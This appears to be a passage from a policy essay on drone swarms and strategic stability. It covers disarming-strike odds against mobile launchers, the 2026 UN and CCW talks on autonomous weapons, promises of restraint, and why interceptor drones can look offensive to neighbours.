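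An attacker that wants to disarm a nuclear power has the same problem that air defences normally have, since it must stop every weapon. If it has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of 50 mobile launchers, five survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 50 is about 0.5%. The danger of being disarmed is greater for countries such as Pakistan and North Korea, which depend heavily on mobile launchers and have no comparable submarine force.

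The more plausible danger is that a government misreads a conventional attack. Russia's published policy allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Its leaders might see the loss of several warning radars as preparation for a nuclear strike, even if the attacker only wanted to clear a path for ordinary drones. Russia responded to Ukraine's attacks in 2024 and 2025 with conventional weapons. That is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia had no reason to expect a nuclear strike from it. Russia would find the same attack by the United States far more alarming.

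Governments can reduce this risk without better interceptors by putting bombers in concrete shelters, keeping more of their submarines at sea and having several independent ways of detecting missiles. Fearon notes that the effect of nuclear weapons depends on how countries deploy them. Weapons that can survive an attack favour defence, while bombers crowded onto exposed airfields give an enemy a reason to attack.

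### Limits on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified and that works by consensus. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons. That month, the Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the treaty talks proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Midway through the review conference in November, 98 governments favoured binding rules, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots' own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

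The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but accepted that others would view it less favourably. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that the text was weakened overnight. At about 2 am it still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they had been removed by 3.30 am. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the final wording supports his account.

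Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Countries that feel exposed are the least willing to give up weapons, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have now left the treaty because they want mines against a possible Russian invasion.

Even a strong treaty on autonomy might do little to reduce exposure, because most of the long-range damage in Ukraine has come from drones that follow stored routes and do not choose their own targets. Inspectors would also struggle to check limits on software, which an army could change after they left. If the treaty covered interceptors, it could harm defenders, who need autonomy to hit moving drones without a pilot for each interceptor. Limits on the number or range of attack drones would address exposure more directly and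 be easier to check, but the talks have focused on human control over the use of force.

### Defence first, and promises of restraint

A government could try to field defences before its rivals have an effective swarm. A large defensive advantage would let it deter attacks with few weapons, as in the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. But it would be exposed until the defences were ready, and a government that announces they will be complete in two years tells an enemy when its opportunity will end. Shelters, spare transformers and stocks of fuel are less likely to provoke an early attack, since they take effect one site at a time and threaten nobody.

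Governments can also promise not to use swarms first, or not to attack certain targets. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992 despite repeated fighting. A similar promise could cover warning radars and nuclear power stations. It would be easy to make, but Jervis points out that leaders can't bind their successors or even be sure of their own future policy. A promise is more believable if the country also deploys its forces in a way that makes the promise hard to break. According to Blagden, defensive realists think a country's military posture can show its intentions, while offensive realists consider this hopeless.

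Fearon suggests that agreements could help countries settle on defensive deployments when each would accept such a deployment if the others did. European leaders may have done something like this after Napoleon, when they had seen what mass armies could do and knew that if one country built such an army, its rivals would too. Agreements could work between two countries that both fear a swarm attack, but not if either is planning one.

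### Interceptors that can attack

Jervis argues that countries can escape much of the security dilemma if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, but interceptor drones look too much like attack drones. Ukrainian soldiers first made interceptors out of FPVs, which are attack drones, and a country could convert them back. It could also retrain the guidance software to recognise vehicles instead of Shaheds, and switch its interceptor factories to making attack drones. A neighbour that counts 100,000 interceptors therefore can't be sure they are for defence.

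Interceptors could worry a neighbour even if nobody converted them for attack, because a country that can stop most retaliation has less to lose by attacking. American and Soviet leaders had the same objection to missile defences when they limited them in 1972. A country that buys both interceptors and long-range attack drones will find it especially hard to persuade others that it only wants protection.

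Short range makes interceptors less threatening. The Zerov-8 can reach only 20 kilometres, so if a country keeps such interceptors beside the assets they protect, most of them can't reach its neighbours. Near a border, keeping them out of range of the neighbour can weaken the defence. Vilnius is about 30 kilometres from Belarus, so Zerov-8s based in the city couldn't reach Belarusian territory. But they would meet incoming drones later than interceptors based closer to the border, and would have less time for a second attempt.
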